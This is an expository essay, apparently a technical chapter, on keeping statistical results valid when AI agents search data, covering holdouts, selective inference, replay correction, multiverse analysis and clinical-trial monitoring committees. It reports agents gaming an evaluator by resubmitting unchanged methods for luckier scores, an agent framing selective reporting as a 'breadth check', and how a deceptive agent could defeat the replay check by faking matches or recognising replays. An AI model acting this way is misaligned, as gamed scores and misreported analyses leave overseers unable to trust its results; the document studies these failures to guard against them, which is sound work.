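*FML-bench* (2026) separates the data in a similar way for 18 research tasks. Agents see only validation scores during the search. When their budget runs out, the benchmark software takes the program with the best validation score and tests it once on held-out data.

Many working loops have no such final test. An O'Reilly article reports that Andrej Karpathy's autoresearch agent ran 700 experiments against one validation measure in 48 hours and found 20 improvements. The article also describes its writer's own overnight run of 40 experiments, which kept nine changes. If scores varied only by chance, a loop that keeps each new best score would keep about six changes out of 700, or three out of 40. Both runs therefore probably found real improvements, but the counts don't show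 which changes scored well only by chance. In the overnight run, a code-checking tool had also altered a training setting before many of the experiments, so their plausible-looking scores came from a setting the agent hadn't chosen.

If several candidates remain at the end of a search, the agent can test all of them on data it hasn't used. Farzaneh and Simeone (2026), in *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection From Tuning to Guarantees*, describe such a procedure for a list of settings fixed beforehand. For each setting, the analyst tests the null hypothesis that its true error rate is above an acceptable limit, and corrects for the number of settings. Suppose the limit is 10% and there are 1,000 fresh items. A single candidate passes at the 5% significance level if it fails on at most 84 items. With 20 candidates and a Bonferroni correction, each may fail on at most 73.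 The correction is small, but it is valid only if the agent doesn't use the results to add new candidates to the list.

### Separate tests for searching, choosing and confirming

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes a large automated search that used several levels of testing. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 looked for ways to train small language models to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). For each behaviour, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours and shared their results.

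The agents tried to raise a combined score on three to five benchmarks. They submitted trained models to a separate evaluator and received only the scores, not the test items. Another benchmark for each behaviour was held out on a user account that the agents had no permission to read. The method that ranked highest in the search beat the untrained model on the held-out benchmark for all ten behaviours.

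The researchers then used the held-out benchmark to choose among the leading methods, so its scores for the chosen methods were no longer unbiased. For the final test they used Petri, an auditing tool in which another AI model invents new scenarios and talks with the model under test. They had not used Petri scores to select anything, so this result was free of that bias. The chosen methods did better than the untrained models in almost every comparison.

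The search scores were too high. Chen and colleagues note this when they compare the agents' best method with ideas from 28 human researchers, because the agents' figure was the highest of about 150 noisy scores. They also audited methods from different points in the ranking for two behaviours. Lower audit scores are safer. On deception, a method near the middle scored 5.4, the winner 5.7 and the untrained model 7.5. On prompt injection, which means obeying instructions hidden in the data a model processes, the middle method scored 2.5, the winner 2.1 and the untrained model 8.7. Methods near the middle of the ranking had already achieved most of the safety gain. With only four methods audited per behaviour, the researchers couldn't tell whether progress had stopped or just slowed.

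A check for side effects was less informative. It required each method to preserve the model's general abilities, but the samples were too small to detect a drop of less than about 11 to 13 points. Every method passed, even though scores for following instructions fell for all ten chosen methods. Such a consistent fall would be very unlikely if the methods had no effect on this ability.

In another experiment, a team of agents used a single prompt injection benchmark to search for better methods. Its best method closed 70.9% of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score on that benchmark. On two other benchmarks it closed 2.0% and −11.9%, meaning the model got worse on the second. Neither the reusable holdout nor the Ladder would have prevented this, because they only protect against fitting the particular items in a sample, and this method would probably have worked on new items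 from the same benchmark. To find out whether an improvement carries over to other situations, a team needs a test from a different source.

Some agents also tried to exploit chance. The researchers found cheating in 39 of 1,601 submissions, and in 26 of these the agent had resubmitted an unchanged method hoping for a higher score. One agent called this "a lottery on a fixed-quality model". One of the resubmissions reached the top three of its ranking. Recording the average score from all runs of the same method, instead of the highest, would remove the reason to resubmit.

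## Correcting a reported result for the search that produced it

Error budgets and guarded holdouts restrict an agent while it works. Many teams instead let an agent search a data set freely, then have to decide how much to trust the one result it reports. If they kept some data from the agent, they can test the result on that data. If the agent has seen all the data, they can rerun it on parts of the data and measure how much its choice depended on the results.

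### Sample splitting and its cost

In sample splitting, the team divides the data at random before the agent starts. The agent explores one part and chooses a single analysis, which the team then runs on the other part. The ordinary p-value from the second part is valid however the agent searched, as long as the search stayed independent of that part. *On Selecting and Conditioning in Multiple Testing and Selective Inference* (2022) describes the selection step as "completely unconstrained" under this condition.

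Splitting the data reduces statistical power. In the simulated job programme with 2,000 participants and a true employment effect of 6.2 percentage points, a test chosen in advance detects the effect 78.8% of the time. With half the participants, the same test would detect it about 50% of the time. The agent would also have only 1,000 participants to guide its search, so it would more often pick an outcome that the programme doesn't affect.

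Some of this loss is avoidable, because the agent's choice usually doesn't use all the information in the first half. Data carving includes the leftover information in the final test. According to *Optimal Inference After Model Selection* (2014), it can do much better than splitting, but the thresholds can be hard to compute.

Splitting is sometimes impossible. If an agent can run each training recipe only once, there is no second run of the winning recipe to set aside. Splitting a survey of 46 countries leaves 23 in each half, which may be too few for either purpose. Once the agent has seen all the data, it's too late to split them.

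### Validity given the agent's choice

A correction made after the search needs a clear target, such as requiring the reported intervals to contain the true value 90% of the time, averaged over everything the agent might report. Neufeld, Perry and Witten (*Inference conditional on selection*, 2026) show what this average can hide.

In one simulation, a single candidate in a group, such as a set of social programmes, had a true effect of 4 and the rest had none. Each measurement had a typical error of 1. The analyst reported the candidate with the highest measured effect, with a 90% interval widened by a Bonferroni correction. The interval contained that candidate's true effect 98.3% of the time overall, but only 81.1% of the time when the analyst had picked a candidate with no effect. Ordinary 90% intervals never contained it in those cases.

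Conditional validity is a stricter target. It requires the stated error rate to hold separately for each analysis the agent might report. For a test at the 5% level, this means that

P(p ≤ 0.05 | the agent reports analysis q) ≤ 0.05

whenever the null hypothesis of q is true. Conditional selective inference is the branch of statistics that constructs such tests. A method that meets this target also meets the overall one, but the Bonferroni example shows that the reverse is false.

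When the selection rule is known, the correction can be a short calculation. Suppose an agent tests ten recipes on separate items and reports the one with the highest z-score, 2.5, which has a one-sided p-value of 0.0062. If the runner-up scored 1.0, the agent would have reported this recipe only if it scored higher than that, so we compare it with useless recipes that also score above 1.0. A useless recipe does so 15.9% of the time, so the corrected p-value is 0.0062/0.159, or about 0.04. If the runner-up scored 2.4, the corrected p-value is 0.76.

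When the top results are nearly tied, conditioning on the selection leaves almost no evidence for the winner. The resulting confidence intervals can become extremely wide, and Neufeld and colleagues accept that an overall guarantee may be a more realistic target when the conditional one leaves no power. The calculation also requires an explicit selection rule, which nobody can write down for a language model that reads a folder of files and selects what looks interesting.

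### Measuring selection by replay

Gunsilius and colleagues measure how the agent's rule for choosing which analysis to report affects the reported p-value, so they don't have to write the rule down. They illustrate this effect with a two-analysis example where the rule is known. The agent reports analysis A with probability 1 − p, where p is A's p-value, and a test at the 5% level then gives false positives 9.75% of the time.

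If there is no effect, the agent reports A on half of all data sets. On data sets where A's p-value is p or lower, it reports A with an average probability of 1 − p/2. It is therefore (1 − p/2)/0.5 = 2 − p times as likely to report A when A looks at least this good. The corrected p-value is the reported one multiplied by that ratio:

p × (2 − p) = 2p − p².

The correction raises a reported p-value of 0.05 to 0.0975, which is the true false-positive rate. A result is significant at the 5% level after correction only if its reported p-value is about 0.025 or less.

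The economists call this ratio the selection multiplier. They estimate it for a real agent by replay, building on a general theory of corrected p-values from *Selective inference is easier with p-values* (2024).

1. Save the program the agent wrote for its reported analysis, and the p-value p it gives on the full data.
2. Draw many random subsamples, for example 200 of the 2,000 participants, and run the saved program on each.
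3. Sort the subsamples into a favourable group, where the program gives a p-value of p or less, and an unfavourable group with the rest.
4. Give subsamples from both groups to fresh copies of the agent, with the original prompt, and count how often they choose the same analysis.

If the agent chooses the original analysis in a share a₁ of the favourable replays and a share a₀ of the unfavourable ones, then

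corrected p = p × a₁ / [p × a₁ + (1 − p) × a₀].

The denominator estimates how often the agent would choose this analysis if there were no effect, because a fraction p of data sets would then be favourable. If the agent is equally likely to choose the analysis whether or not the data set is favourable, the p-value doesn't change. If it chooses the analysis only when the data set is favourable, the corrected p-value is 1.

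The economists applied this correction to GPT-6-Luna's brief for the pro-immigration think tank, which reported that immigration was associated with lower support for the unemployed (p = 0.0123). They ran the replays on subsamples of 16 of the 46 countries. Luna chose the same analysis in 79 of 500 favourable replays and 32 of 500 unfavourable ones. This gave a multiplier of 2.42, which raised the p-value to 0.0299. The finding was still significant, although Luna had clearly selected it. In its log, Luna had described its tests of the other outcomes as a "breadth check, not a result-driven decision".

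Each replayed agent states its own statistical model and null hypothesis before it sees the original agent's statement, so the original can't influence its choice. It then judges whether the two statements match. The economists also update any sample sizes in the data description, because agents in early experiments noticed mismatches and spent time trying to reconcile them. They draw each subsample without repeating any participant, since an agent might react to duplicates too.

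The same reported p-value can require very different corrections. In another test, the economists gave Luna a menu of 108 regressions on the immigration data and told it which rule to follow. On the full data, all three rules in the table led to the same analysis, with a p-value of 0.026. The exact values come from a program that applied each rule to 20,000 subsamples.

| Rule | Same choice in favourable replays | Same choice in unfavourable replays | Corrected p | Exact value |
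|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always report the analysis named in advance | 100 of 100 | 100 of 100 | 0.026 | 0.026 |
| Report the most negative result | 32 of 199 | 23 of 200 | 0.035 | 0.038 |
| Report the named analysis if it is negative and significant, otherwise the most negative alternative | 198 of 200 | 9 of 200 | 0.366 | 0.350 |

The third rule resembles an analyst who starts with a sensible default and tries something else only if the default isn't significant. The default was significant on the full data, so a log of that run might show a single test. The replays reveal the selection because they show what the analyst does when the default isn't significant.

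### False positives and power after correction

Luna had reported a significant result in 97 of the 99 job-programme data sets with no effect. The economists replayed Luna on 640 subsamples of each data set and counted a finding as significant only if the upper confidence limit of its corrected p-value was below 0.05. Five findings passed, a false-positive rate of 5.1%. In the placebo versions of three published studies, with 240 replays each, 6 of 102 passed, or 5.9%. Because each experiment had only about 100 data sets, the true rates could be anywhere from roughly 2% to 12%.

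The corrections were large. In the job-programme data, Luna chose its original analysis in 10.1% of favourable replays and 0.31% of unfavourable ones. The median correction multiplied the reported p-value by 19, which would turn 0.01 into 0.19.

For 19 of the 99 data sets, the agent never chose the original analysis again in the replays. The formula then gives no result, and the economists treat the finding as not significant. That was correct here because every finding was false, but they would treat a true finding the same way if the agent had reached it by an unusual route.

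The table shows how often each approach detected a real effect on employment. The last row is a calculation from the first.

| Test | Effect of 6.2 points | Effect of 9.6 points |
|---|---|---|
| Employment test chosen in advance, all participants | 78.8% | 99.0% |
| Agent's chosen analysis, run on new data | 67.9% | 98.0% |
| Agent's result after replay correction | 49.5% | 87.9% |
| Employment test chosen in advance, half the participants | about 50% | about 86% |

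Replay therefore has about the same power as splitting the data in half when the agent picks the right outcome from its half. Splitting would do somewhat worse in practice, because the agent would sometimes pick the wrong outcome. But splitting needs only one run of the agent, while each replay result in the table took 240 more. More replays might raise the power, since the method was stricter than necessary with 240, giving only 2.0% false positives on the data sets with no effect. For a team that can still set data aside, splitting takes much less computation and relies on fewer assumptions about the agent. Replay is more useful when the team can't split the data or didn't do so in time.

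A correction can also be unnecessary. On the minimum-wage data, Claude Sonnet 5.5 returned to its original analysis equally often whether or not the result was favourable, so its multiplier was 1.00 and its p-value stayed at 0.041. Luna's p-value on the same data rose from 0.025 to 0.043, with an upper limit of 0.052, so it narrowly failed the test.

### When the replay correction fails

The method draws random subsamples, so it requires independent units, such as people, shops or whole countries. It doesn't cover time series. It also doesn't cover adaptive experiments, in which earlier results determine what the agent measures next, because a random subset of those measurements doesn't resemble an experiment the agent could have run. Replay corrects only for the choice of analysis on a fixed data set, so decisions about stopping or sampling need their own methods.

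The prompt must not depend on the data. A researcher who reads the first result and asks for something clearer, or who runs five agents and keeps the most striking report, adds a human choice that the replays don't reproduce.

The agent's choices must also be similar on small and large samples. For example, an agent that examines a subgroup only if it contains at least 100 people may search dozens of subgroups with 2,000 participants, but it will search hardly any with 200. The replays would then understate the selection, and running more of them wouldn't help. The agent must also choose the reported analysis reasonably often, which is unlikely after a prompt such as "find me something interesting".

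Even if all this holds, the proof applies only in the limit of very large data sets. One difficulty is that the subsamples come from data that already led the agent to this analysis, so they may share the features that attracted it. Gunsilius and colleagues prove that this can shift the agent's probability of choosing the analysis by at most

√[(m/2n) × ln(1/ρ)],

where m is the size of the subsample, n is the size of the full data set and ρ is the probability that the agent chooses the analysis on new data. With 200 of 2,000 participants and an analysis the agent chooses one time in ten, the limit is 34 percentage points. That is too loose to guarantee much, so confidence in the method at ordinary sample sizes rests on the simulations.

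The "Trust your agent" assumption also covers the replays, where each agent must correctly judge whether its analysis matches the original. A second model can catch honest mistakes. The economists used a stronger model to check Luna's matches on the minimum-wage data.

A deceptive agent could defeat the correction. If it falsely claimed a match in every unfavourable replay, the corrected p-value under the third rule in the earlier table would fall from 0.366 to 0.026. A team could catch this by running the original and replayed programs on the same few subsamples and comparing their estimates. This check wouldn't help if the agent recognised the replay and deliberately stuck to its original analysis, because the matches would then be real. The economists kept any sign of the replay out of the agent's workspace, but they don't claim that this would stop a deceptive agent.

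### Why an agent's own correction is not enough

Agents often correct for multiple tests without being asked. On the minimum-wage data, GPT-6.1-Sol counted the 26 specifications it had run and applied the Holm correction, a refinement of Bonferroni. This raised its p-value from 0.027 to 0.70, whereas the replay method gave 0.053.

Holm's guarantee applies to a list of tests that someone fixed before seeing the data, and the list must include every analysis the agent might have reported on other data. Sol's list contained only what it tried on these data. It counted 6 to 194 tests in replays on subsamples, and 12 to 1,252 in 200 placebo runs on the full data. Between 25% and 36% of its replays ended in an analysis that wasn't among the original 26.

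A complete list would make the correction even stricter. Sol and the other agents chose 129 different analyses across the replays, and a Bonferroni correction for just 38 raises the p-value from 0.027 to 1. Sol's list was therefore too short for a valid correction, although correcting for it was already enough to make the result non-significant. Correcting for the number of tests penalizes the agent for every analysis it looked at, even if the results had little influence on which one it reported.

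The agents also applied their corrections inconsistently. In the job-programme data sets with no effect, Luna corrected 58% of its significant findings, while the other three agents corrected nearly all of theirs. But only 7% to 25% of the reports gave the corrected p-value in the opening, and no agent ever returned the corrected p-value as its official result.

Sol's own corrections reduced power when the effect was real. Sol reported the same analysis for 49 data sets with a moderate effect, but it corrected for 18 tests in 40 of them and made no correction in the other nine. After these corrections, 30 of the 49 findings were still significant. The economists also ranked each p-value among those from 51 runs in which Sol had reported the same analysis on data with no effect. Under this conditional correction, those 30 findings and nine more were significant. An agent's correction is useful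 as a warning that it searched widely, but nobody can state the error rate of the resulting p-value.

### Comparing a result with other possible analyses

Replay runs the same agent and prompt on changed data. In a multiverse analysis, researchers instead keep the data the same and run many defensible combinations of choices about outcomes, exclusions and adjustments. A specification curve plots the resulting estimates from lowest to highest and shows the choices behind each one. Bertran and colleagues drew such a curve from their AI analysts' work on television news, and even the analyses that passed the audit included both positive and negative estimates.

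Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, turn the curve into a number, the m-value. For a reported result, it is

m = 2 × the smaller of (share of analyses with a result as low or lower, share with a result as high or higher).

An m-value of 0.03 means that the result is among the most extreme 3% of analyses. The analyses come from a procedure called Agentic Bootstrap. For the immigration question, 60 agents with pro-immigration, anti-immigration or neutral instructions each tried 100 specifications. After a review of the methods, 4,392 specifications remained, and the whole set cost about $100.

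The estimates were negative in 71% of these specifications. The measure of immigration mattered most. Specifications that used the number of immigrants living in a country tended to give negative results, while those that used the yearly flow tended to give positive ones. The middle 95% of estimates covered a range 2.8 times as wide as the average analysis's 95% confidence interval, so a reader of any single analysis would greatly underestimate the uncertainty.

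Miao and colleagues then placed 897 analyses by human research teams on the same scale. If the teams' results had been random draws from the agents' set, 5% would have had an m-value below 0.05, but 13.5% did. Among statistically significant results, the share below 0.05 was 40% for the human teams and 16.7% for the agents. They see this as a sign of selective reporting. It could also mean that people analyse data in more varied ways than one language model does, since about a fifth of the human analyses used types of model that the agents hadn't tried.

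An m-value measures how unusual a result is, not how the agent chose it, so it doesn't correct a p-value. Gunsilius and colleagues computed both for Luna's think-tank finding. About 12% of 811 alternative analyses gave a result at least as negative, for an m-value of 0.23. The finding was therefore unremarkable among the alternatives, yet in the replays Luna was more than twice as likely to choose it when it looked favourable. Conversely, an analysis fixed in advance for good scientific reasons can have a low m-value and a valid p-value.

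The m-value also depends on which alternatives the agents generate. Adding more agents with extreme anti-immigration instructions would make a strongly negative result look ordinary. The agents also saw their earlier results before choosing what to try next, so selection affects the comparison set too. Changing the model mattered less. When Miao and colleagues rebuilt the set with a different model, the m-values for 93% of the human results stayed on the same side of 0.05.

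A fixed list of analytic choices can miss important ones. *ForkSCOPE* (2026) reports that about a third of the 1,120 decisions recovered from Bertran and colleagues' analyses were missing from their list, including one that changed a conclusion. Adding every conceivable alternative also has risks. *Agentic Path Maps* (2026) warns that including many poorly justified analyses can hide a real effect, and that AI-made multiverses could make p-hacking easier by giving researchers more results to choose from.

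The list of alternatives therefore needs to be chosen without knowledge of the results, just as a single analysis does. *An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research* (2026) describes one way to do this, in a project that used Claude agents to re-examine 324 papers. The agents that rebuilt and reviewed each data set weren't allowed to estimate the treatment's effect on any outcome. Another agent then fixed the full grid of alternatives, and how to test each one, before any agent estimated them. None of the agents could read published critiques or replications of the paper they were re-examining, since these might have revealed which alternatives would overturn its result.

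## Monitoring committees and restricted access in clinical trials

The AI agents that rebuilt the finance data sets couldn't estimate any treatment effects while they worked. Clinical trials rely on a similar separation. The people who run a trial normally don't know which treatment is ahead until the trial ends. Instead, a monitoring committee, a small group of outside experts, sees the interim results and advises whether to continue, change or stop the trial. FDA's *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024), a draft guidance, traces the idea of a formal committee to a 1967 report that advisers wrote for the US National Heart Institute. They didn't expect people closely involved in a trial to judge its interim data objectively.

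### How knowing the results changes a trial

Stricter thresholds and combination tests correct for planned looks at the data and for changes of design, but not for what people do after they learn the results. In the draft of E20, the international guideline on adaptive trials, FDA gives the example of an early result that shows little benefit. Doctors and patients may take it as proof that the drug doesn't work, although the estimate is still unreliable. Fewer patients then join, and more skip doses or drop out. Knowing the results can also change which patients doctors enrol, how they give the treatment and how they assess outcomes.

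Suppose a drug does nothing, and 20% of patients relapse with or without it. Halfway through the trial, the doctors hear that the drug is ahead. They can often guess from side effects who is taking it. From then on they judge borderline cases in the drug's favor, and so fail to record 15% of the relapses in the drug group. The recorded relapse rates in the second half are about 17% with the drug and 20% without it. With 1,000 patients per group in that half, an ordinary test at the 5% level would show the drug to be significantly better about 40% of the time.

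A combination test wouldn't help, because it assumes that a useless drug produces a low second-stage p-value no more often than chance allows. Comparing the two halves of the trial would rarely expose the problem. With another 1,000 patients per group in the first half, fewer than a quarter of such trials would show a statistically significant difference between the effects in the two halves. The FDA wants companies to consider such differences when they interpret a trial, but it puts more weight on keeping the results from people who could act on them.

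Restricting access to interim results also leaves a company freer to amend its trial. The company may have good reasons for a change that have nothing to do with the trial's results, such as a safety problem in another study. In its 2019 guidance on adaptive trials, FDA notes that a change based only on outside information doesn't affect the validity of the statistics. But if the people who made the change had seen the interim results, it is very hard to show that those results played no part.

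If outside information suggests a new outcome measure or subgroup, the FDA wants the sponsor or the trial's steering committee to propose the change, because the monitoring committee knows which choice would favour the drug. The monitoring committee can still recommend changes to protect patients, such as a lower dose.

### Who sees what

The sponsor is the company or institution responsible for the trial, and the investigators are the doctors who treat and assess the participants. Under the 2024 draft, the main groups have different access to the data during the trial.

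| Group | Task | Interim data it sees |
|---|---|---|
| Sponsor's trial team | Manages the trial | Totals for all patients combined |
| Investigators | Treat and assess participants | Their own patients, usually without knowing who gets which treatment |
| Steering committee | Oversees recruitment and conduct | Totals for all patients combined |
| Outcome committee | Decides whether each reported event meets the trial's definition | Individual cases, without the treatment |
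| Independent statistician | Prepares the confidential reports | All data, by treatment group |
| Monitoring committee | Reviews the reports and makes recommendations | Benefits and harms, by treatment group |

The FDA treats results as unblinded even if a report labels the groups A and B, because a reader could often identify the drug from its known side effects. In an open-label trial, doctors and patients know who receives which treatment, but the agency still recommends hiding the combined results so that a doctor who knows how a few patients fared can't tell how the whole trial is going.

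Before the first interim analysis, and ideally before the first patient enrols, every committee member agrees to a written charter. It sets out the meeting schedule, the reports members will receive, the criteria for stopping early, the recommendations members may make and the steps for keeping results confidential. The committee also works through hypothetical results with the sponsor in advance. If the plan allows adaptations, the committee should apply the plan and not look for new things to change once it has seen the data. For complicated designs, the sponsor can set up a separate adaptation committee so that the monitoring committee can concentrate on safety.

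Monitoring committee meetings usually have an open and a closed session. In the open session, the sponsor and investigators can discuss recruitment, dropouts and late data with the committee. Only the members and the statistician who prepared the analyses attend the closed session, where they compare the treatment groups. The committee then gives the sponsor its recommendation, which can be a single sentence if it wants no change. If it recommends a change, it discloses only the data the sponsor needs to decide. The committee keeps separate minutes of the two sessions, and the FDA may ask for the records after the trial.

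Committee members see benefits and harms together because a drug that prevents many deaths may be worth a serious side effect. They usually require less evidence to stop a trial for harm than for benefit.

Committee members may be paid for their work but should have no other ongoing financial relationship with the sponsor or its direct competitors, and no other role in the trial. The FDA also advises against appointing people with strong views about the treatment, which it calls an intellectual conflict of interest. These rules would exclude many of the researchers who know the field best if applied too rigidly, because most have worked with someone involved in the trial. The agency therefore lets sponsors and investigators contribute their knowledge, but limits which sessions they attend and what data they see.

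The independent statistician needs to know the trial well but should have no say in changing it. The FDA considers a trial best protected if this person comes from outside the sponsor. A firewall keeps interim results from the people who run a trial or gain from its outcome. At a public FDA meeting in 2001, a speaker described a sepsis trial of an antibody called HA-1A that had no such firewall. The sponsor's vice president for research and development attended a closed session and saw interim results based on two thirds of the data. After that, the company could no longer show that its decisions about the trial were independent of the results.

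### What the law requires and what regulators recommend

Most of these rules are recommendations. In FDA guidance, "should" means that something is recommended, and a company may take another approach that satisfies the law. US regulations require a monitoring committee only for certain emergency trials, in which doctors may enrol patients who can't give consent. The FDA strongly recommends one whenever participants risk death or serious illness.

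Some related duties are binding. A sponsor must notify the FDA of serious, unexpected harms if there is a reasonable possibility that the drug caused them. If a committee's recommendation suggests such a harm, the sponsor must investigate whether it has to report the harm.

The guidance documents also differ in status. In July 2026, FDA still listed its 2024 text on monitoring committees as a draft that was not in effect. That draft is meant to replace FDA's *Establishment and Operation of Clinical Trial Data Monitoring Committees* (2006). FDA's *Adaptive Design Clinical Trials for Drugs and Biologics Guidance for Industry* (2019) is final but also non-binding.

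The 2019 guidance and the E20 draft both recommend that nobody at the sponsor see results by treatment group, but both allow exceptions. According to the summary *FDA's Advice for Sponsors of Adaptive Design Clinical Trials*, the 2019 guidance calls for a data access plan that states who may see which data and when. It allows limited access for sponsor staff who may need it, for example to choose a dose. Under the E20 draft, the sponsor needs a compelling reason and has to arrange the access in advance. The sponsor should give access to as few people as possible, exclude anyone who helps run the trial, and record who saw what.

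In most cases, the sponsor shouldn't need the results. If the committee recommends a sample size from a plan that both sides have agreed on, designated staff outside the trial team can carry it out without knowing the reason for it. The main exception is a recommendation to stop early, because the sponsor may need the key results to decide whether to accept it.

The guidance isn't binding, but the FDA decides whether a trial is good enough to support a drug. If a company ignores the advice, the agency may not accept its results.

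### How an adaptation can reveal the results

A committee can keep its reports secret and still give away the results through its recommendations. Suppose a trial plans 400 patients per group to detect a difference of 10 percentage points in recovery rates. At the interim analysis, the rule is to choose the sample size that gives the same power for the difference observed so far. The number of patients needed is roughly proportional to 1 divided by the square of the difference. If the sponsor announces a new target of 625 per group, anyone who knows the rule can calculate

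10 × √(400/625) = 8,

and conclude that the drug was about 8 points ahead.

In the E20 draft, the FDA suggests using a rule with only a few possible sample sizes. For example, the trial could stay at 400 patients per group if the interim difference is 9 points or more, and grow to 700 per group if it is between 5 and 9 points. Announcing the increase to 700 would then reveal only that the difference is between 5 and 9 points. The disadvantage is that the sample size fits the interim difference less closely. If the difference is 8 points, the trial enrols 75 more patients per group than it needs. If it is 6 points, the trial needs about 1,100 per group and is about 400 short.

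The sponsor can also keep the exact rule out of the trial protocol, which many people read, and put it in a confidential appendix to the committee's charter. Hospitals may not need to know the new target, because the sponsor can just tell them that the trial hasn't yet enrolled enough patients. Secrecy has practical limits, because someone has to order enough of the drug, and consent forms have to remain accurate.

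Other adaptations reveal information too. If a trial drops one of two doses, outsiders will assume that the dropped dose did worse. If a trial assigns more new patients to the treatment that is ahead, anyone who learns the new ratio can tell which treatment that is. The FDA therefore wants such changes to happen without the sponsor's involvement. But a trial that merely continues after an interim look reveals little. With O'Brien–Fleming thresholds, continuing after the third of five looks shows only that the z-score was between −2.63 and 2.63.

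### The LIGHT trial

Contrave, a weight-loss drug that combines naltrexone and bupropion, slightly raised blood pressure and heart rate in earlier trials. The FDA therefore required its maker, Orexigen, to test whether the drug harmed the heart. *Effect of Naltrexone-Bupropion on Major Adverse Cardiovascular Events* (Nissen, Wolski et al., 2016) describes the resulting trial, LIGHT, from the point of view of its academic leaders, including Steven Nissen, who chaired its steering committee.

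The trial assigned 8,910 overweight or obese patients to Contrave or a placebo and counted heart attacks, strokes and cardiovascular deaths. The hazard ratio compares how fast these events occur in the two groups, and a value below 1 favours Contrave. Before the FDA would consider approval, the results after about a quarter of the planned 378 events had to rule out a hazard ratio of 2.0, a doubling of the risk. The final results had to rule out 1.4. A small team at Orexigen could use the first result to apply for approval, but no one working on the trial was supposed to know it.

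Orexigen received that result in November 2013. When the FDA approved Contrave in September 2014, it said that far more people had learned the result than the application required, and that because of this breach it would not accept the trial as proof that the hazard ratio was below 1.4. Orexigen made the result public in March 2015, through a patent on using the drug to reduce cardiovascular risk and a filing with the US securities regulator. BioCentury's *Release of Contrave data validates FDA's demand for second trial* (2015) reports that Orexigen's share price rose by 32% and that the trial's lead investigator called the release "strictly forbidden".

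Later data did not bear out the early result.

| Share of planned events | Events on placebo | Events on Contrave | Hazard ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 59 | 35 | 0.59 |
| 50% | 102 | 90 | 0.88 |
| 64% (end of trial) | 124 | 119 | 0.95 |

Subtracting the first row from the last leaves 65 later events on placebo and 84 on Contrave. That difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.12), so it doesn't show that the drug is harmful, but the early advantage did not continue.

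The first result had never been strong evidence of a benefit. Its z-score was about 2.5, whereas an O'Brien–Fleming-style threshold with a quarter of the data would be about 4.3, and the plan didn't include a test for benefit at that point. The timing of the events also gave reason for doubt. Contrave patients had 24 fewer events than placebo patients, but only 7 fewer during treatment or within 30 days of the last dose. Among patients who had stopped taking their pills, 12 in the placebo group had died of cardiovascular causes, compared with one in the Contrave group.

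The public release can't have caused the hazard ratio to rise to 0.88, because the data for the halfway analysis date from a month before the release. The favorable early result was probably mostly luck. But the release did end the trial. In May 2015 the steering committee concluded that the trial could no longer succeed and recommended stopping it, and the companies agreed. The committee also published the halfway results, to correct the impression that Contrave protected the heart. Orexigen's shares fell by 14%, according to BioCentury's *Orexigen falls after LIGHT update and trial termination* (2015).

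The halfway confidence interval ran from 0.57 to 1.34, which excludes 1.4. Nissen and colleagues still don't conclude that the trial met its second goal, because the plan allowed that test only after all 378 events. Many patients had also stopped taking the drug, which can hide a real harm. The researchers expected a new trial to take at least three to four years.

### AstraZeneca's vaccine announcement

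On 22 March 2021, AstraZeneca announced that its Covid-19 vaccine had been 79% effective against symptomatic illness in its US trial. BioSpace's *U.S. Officials* reports that the figure came from an interim analysis of 32,449 participants, with 141 cases. Late that day, the trial's monitoring committee told the company and two US agencies that the announcement might rest on outdated data. One of the agencies, the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases, published the concern within hours. Gale (2021) quotes the institute's warning that the company might have given an "incomplete view of the efficacy data".

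In its letter, the board put the efficacy between 69% and 74%, according to ContagionLive's *NIAID, Review Board Challenges New AstraZeneca COVID-19 Vaccine Data* (2021). AstraZeneca replied that its figure came from a planned interim analysis of data up to 17 February. The company added that a preliminary look at the main analysis gave consistent results, according to HCPLive's *AstraZeneca Responds to Outdated Data Claim* (2021). On 25 March it announced that the main analysis had found 76% efficacy, based on 190 cases.

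The board reportedly objected that the 79% figure AstraZeneca announced was older and more favourable than the newer data already available, not that it was miscalculated. Readers can't tell from a confidence interval for the first 141 cases whether more cases have since been counted. The board could object because it had seen the newer data.

The disagreement was over a few percentage points. CIDRAP's *Officials reexamining AstraZeneca COVID vaccine data* reports that Anthony Fauci, the institute's director, still thought the vaccine was probably very good. Raising the alarm in public also had a downside. KFF Health News' *AstraZeneca Will Release More Vaccine Data As Health Officials Detail Worries* describes growing concern that the episode had damaged trust in the vaccine.

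### Criticisms of monitoring committees

A monitoring committee can recommend that a trial stop, but the sponsor makes the decision. The LIGHT committee helped write the plan for keeping the interim results secret but couldn't make Orexigen follow it. Joshua Sharfstein and Bruce Psaty, in an editorial reproduced in The Hospitalist's *Research improprieties, misleading claims*, accuse the company of having "ignored the trial's data monitoring committee, and defied the FDA". The monitoring board for AstraZeneca's trial had more influence because it could alert a government institute that was willing to speak publicly. A committee that reports only to the sponsor and has agreed to keep the data confidential doesn't have that outside support.

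The sponsor also often chooses and pays the members. Rules against other financial ties don't remove members' incentive to stay on good terms with a company that may offer them more committee work. The FDA recommends that the charter include a procedure for identifying members who serve on committees for related or competing products, but its 2024 draft guidance gives no figures on how often such ties affect a committee's recommendations.

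Other critics object to the committee's freedom to depart from the statistical rule. Pink Sheet's *Adaptive Clinical Trials* notes that the 2019 guidance lets a committee deviate from the expected algorithm. In comments published by EMA, the industry federation EFPIA asks that the final E20 guideline acknowledge the risk of giving committees a routine role in deciding whether or how a rule applies. Frequent overrides make a trial's power and size hard to predict.

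However, no rule can anticipate everything. A drug might pass the threshold for preventing heart attacks just as an unexpected number of strokes appears, and few people would want the committee to stop and declare success. Continuing after the result passes the threshold can't raise the false-positive rate, but declaring success before then can. Some statistical methods are valid only if the committee follows the rule exactly. If a trial uses one of them, the E20 draft calls for the protocol to state this requirement, and the committee should know about it before seeing any data.

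The FDA also acknowledges that a committee may be of little use if a trial enrols patients quickly and follows them only briefly, because the trial could be almost over before the members meet. If such a trial still needs oversight, the agency suggests planned pauses, for example before each increase in dose, or an independent monitor who can review the data quickly.

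## Applying plans, sealed data and independent review to AI agents

The people who run a clinical trial write a plan in advance, leave the interim results to a committee, keep records for the regulator and submit to outside review. Each of these safeguards has a counterpart for AI agents. Software can enforce some of them more strictly than a charter can, but an AI reviewer may make the same mistakes as the agent it reviews.

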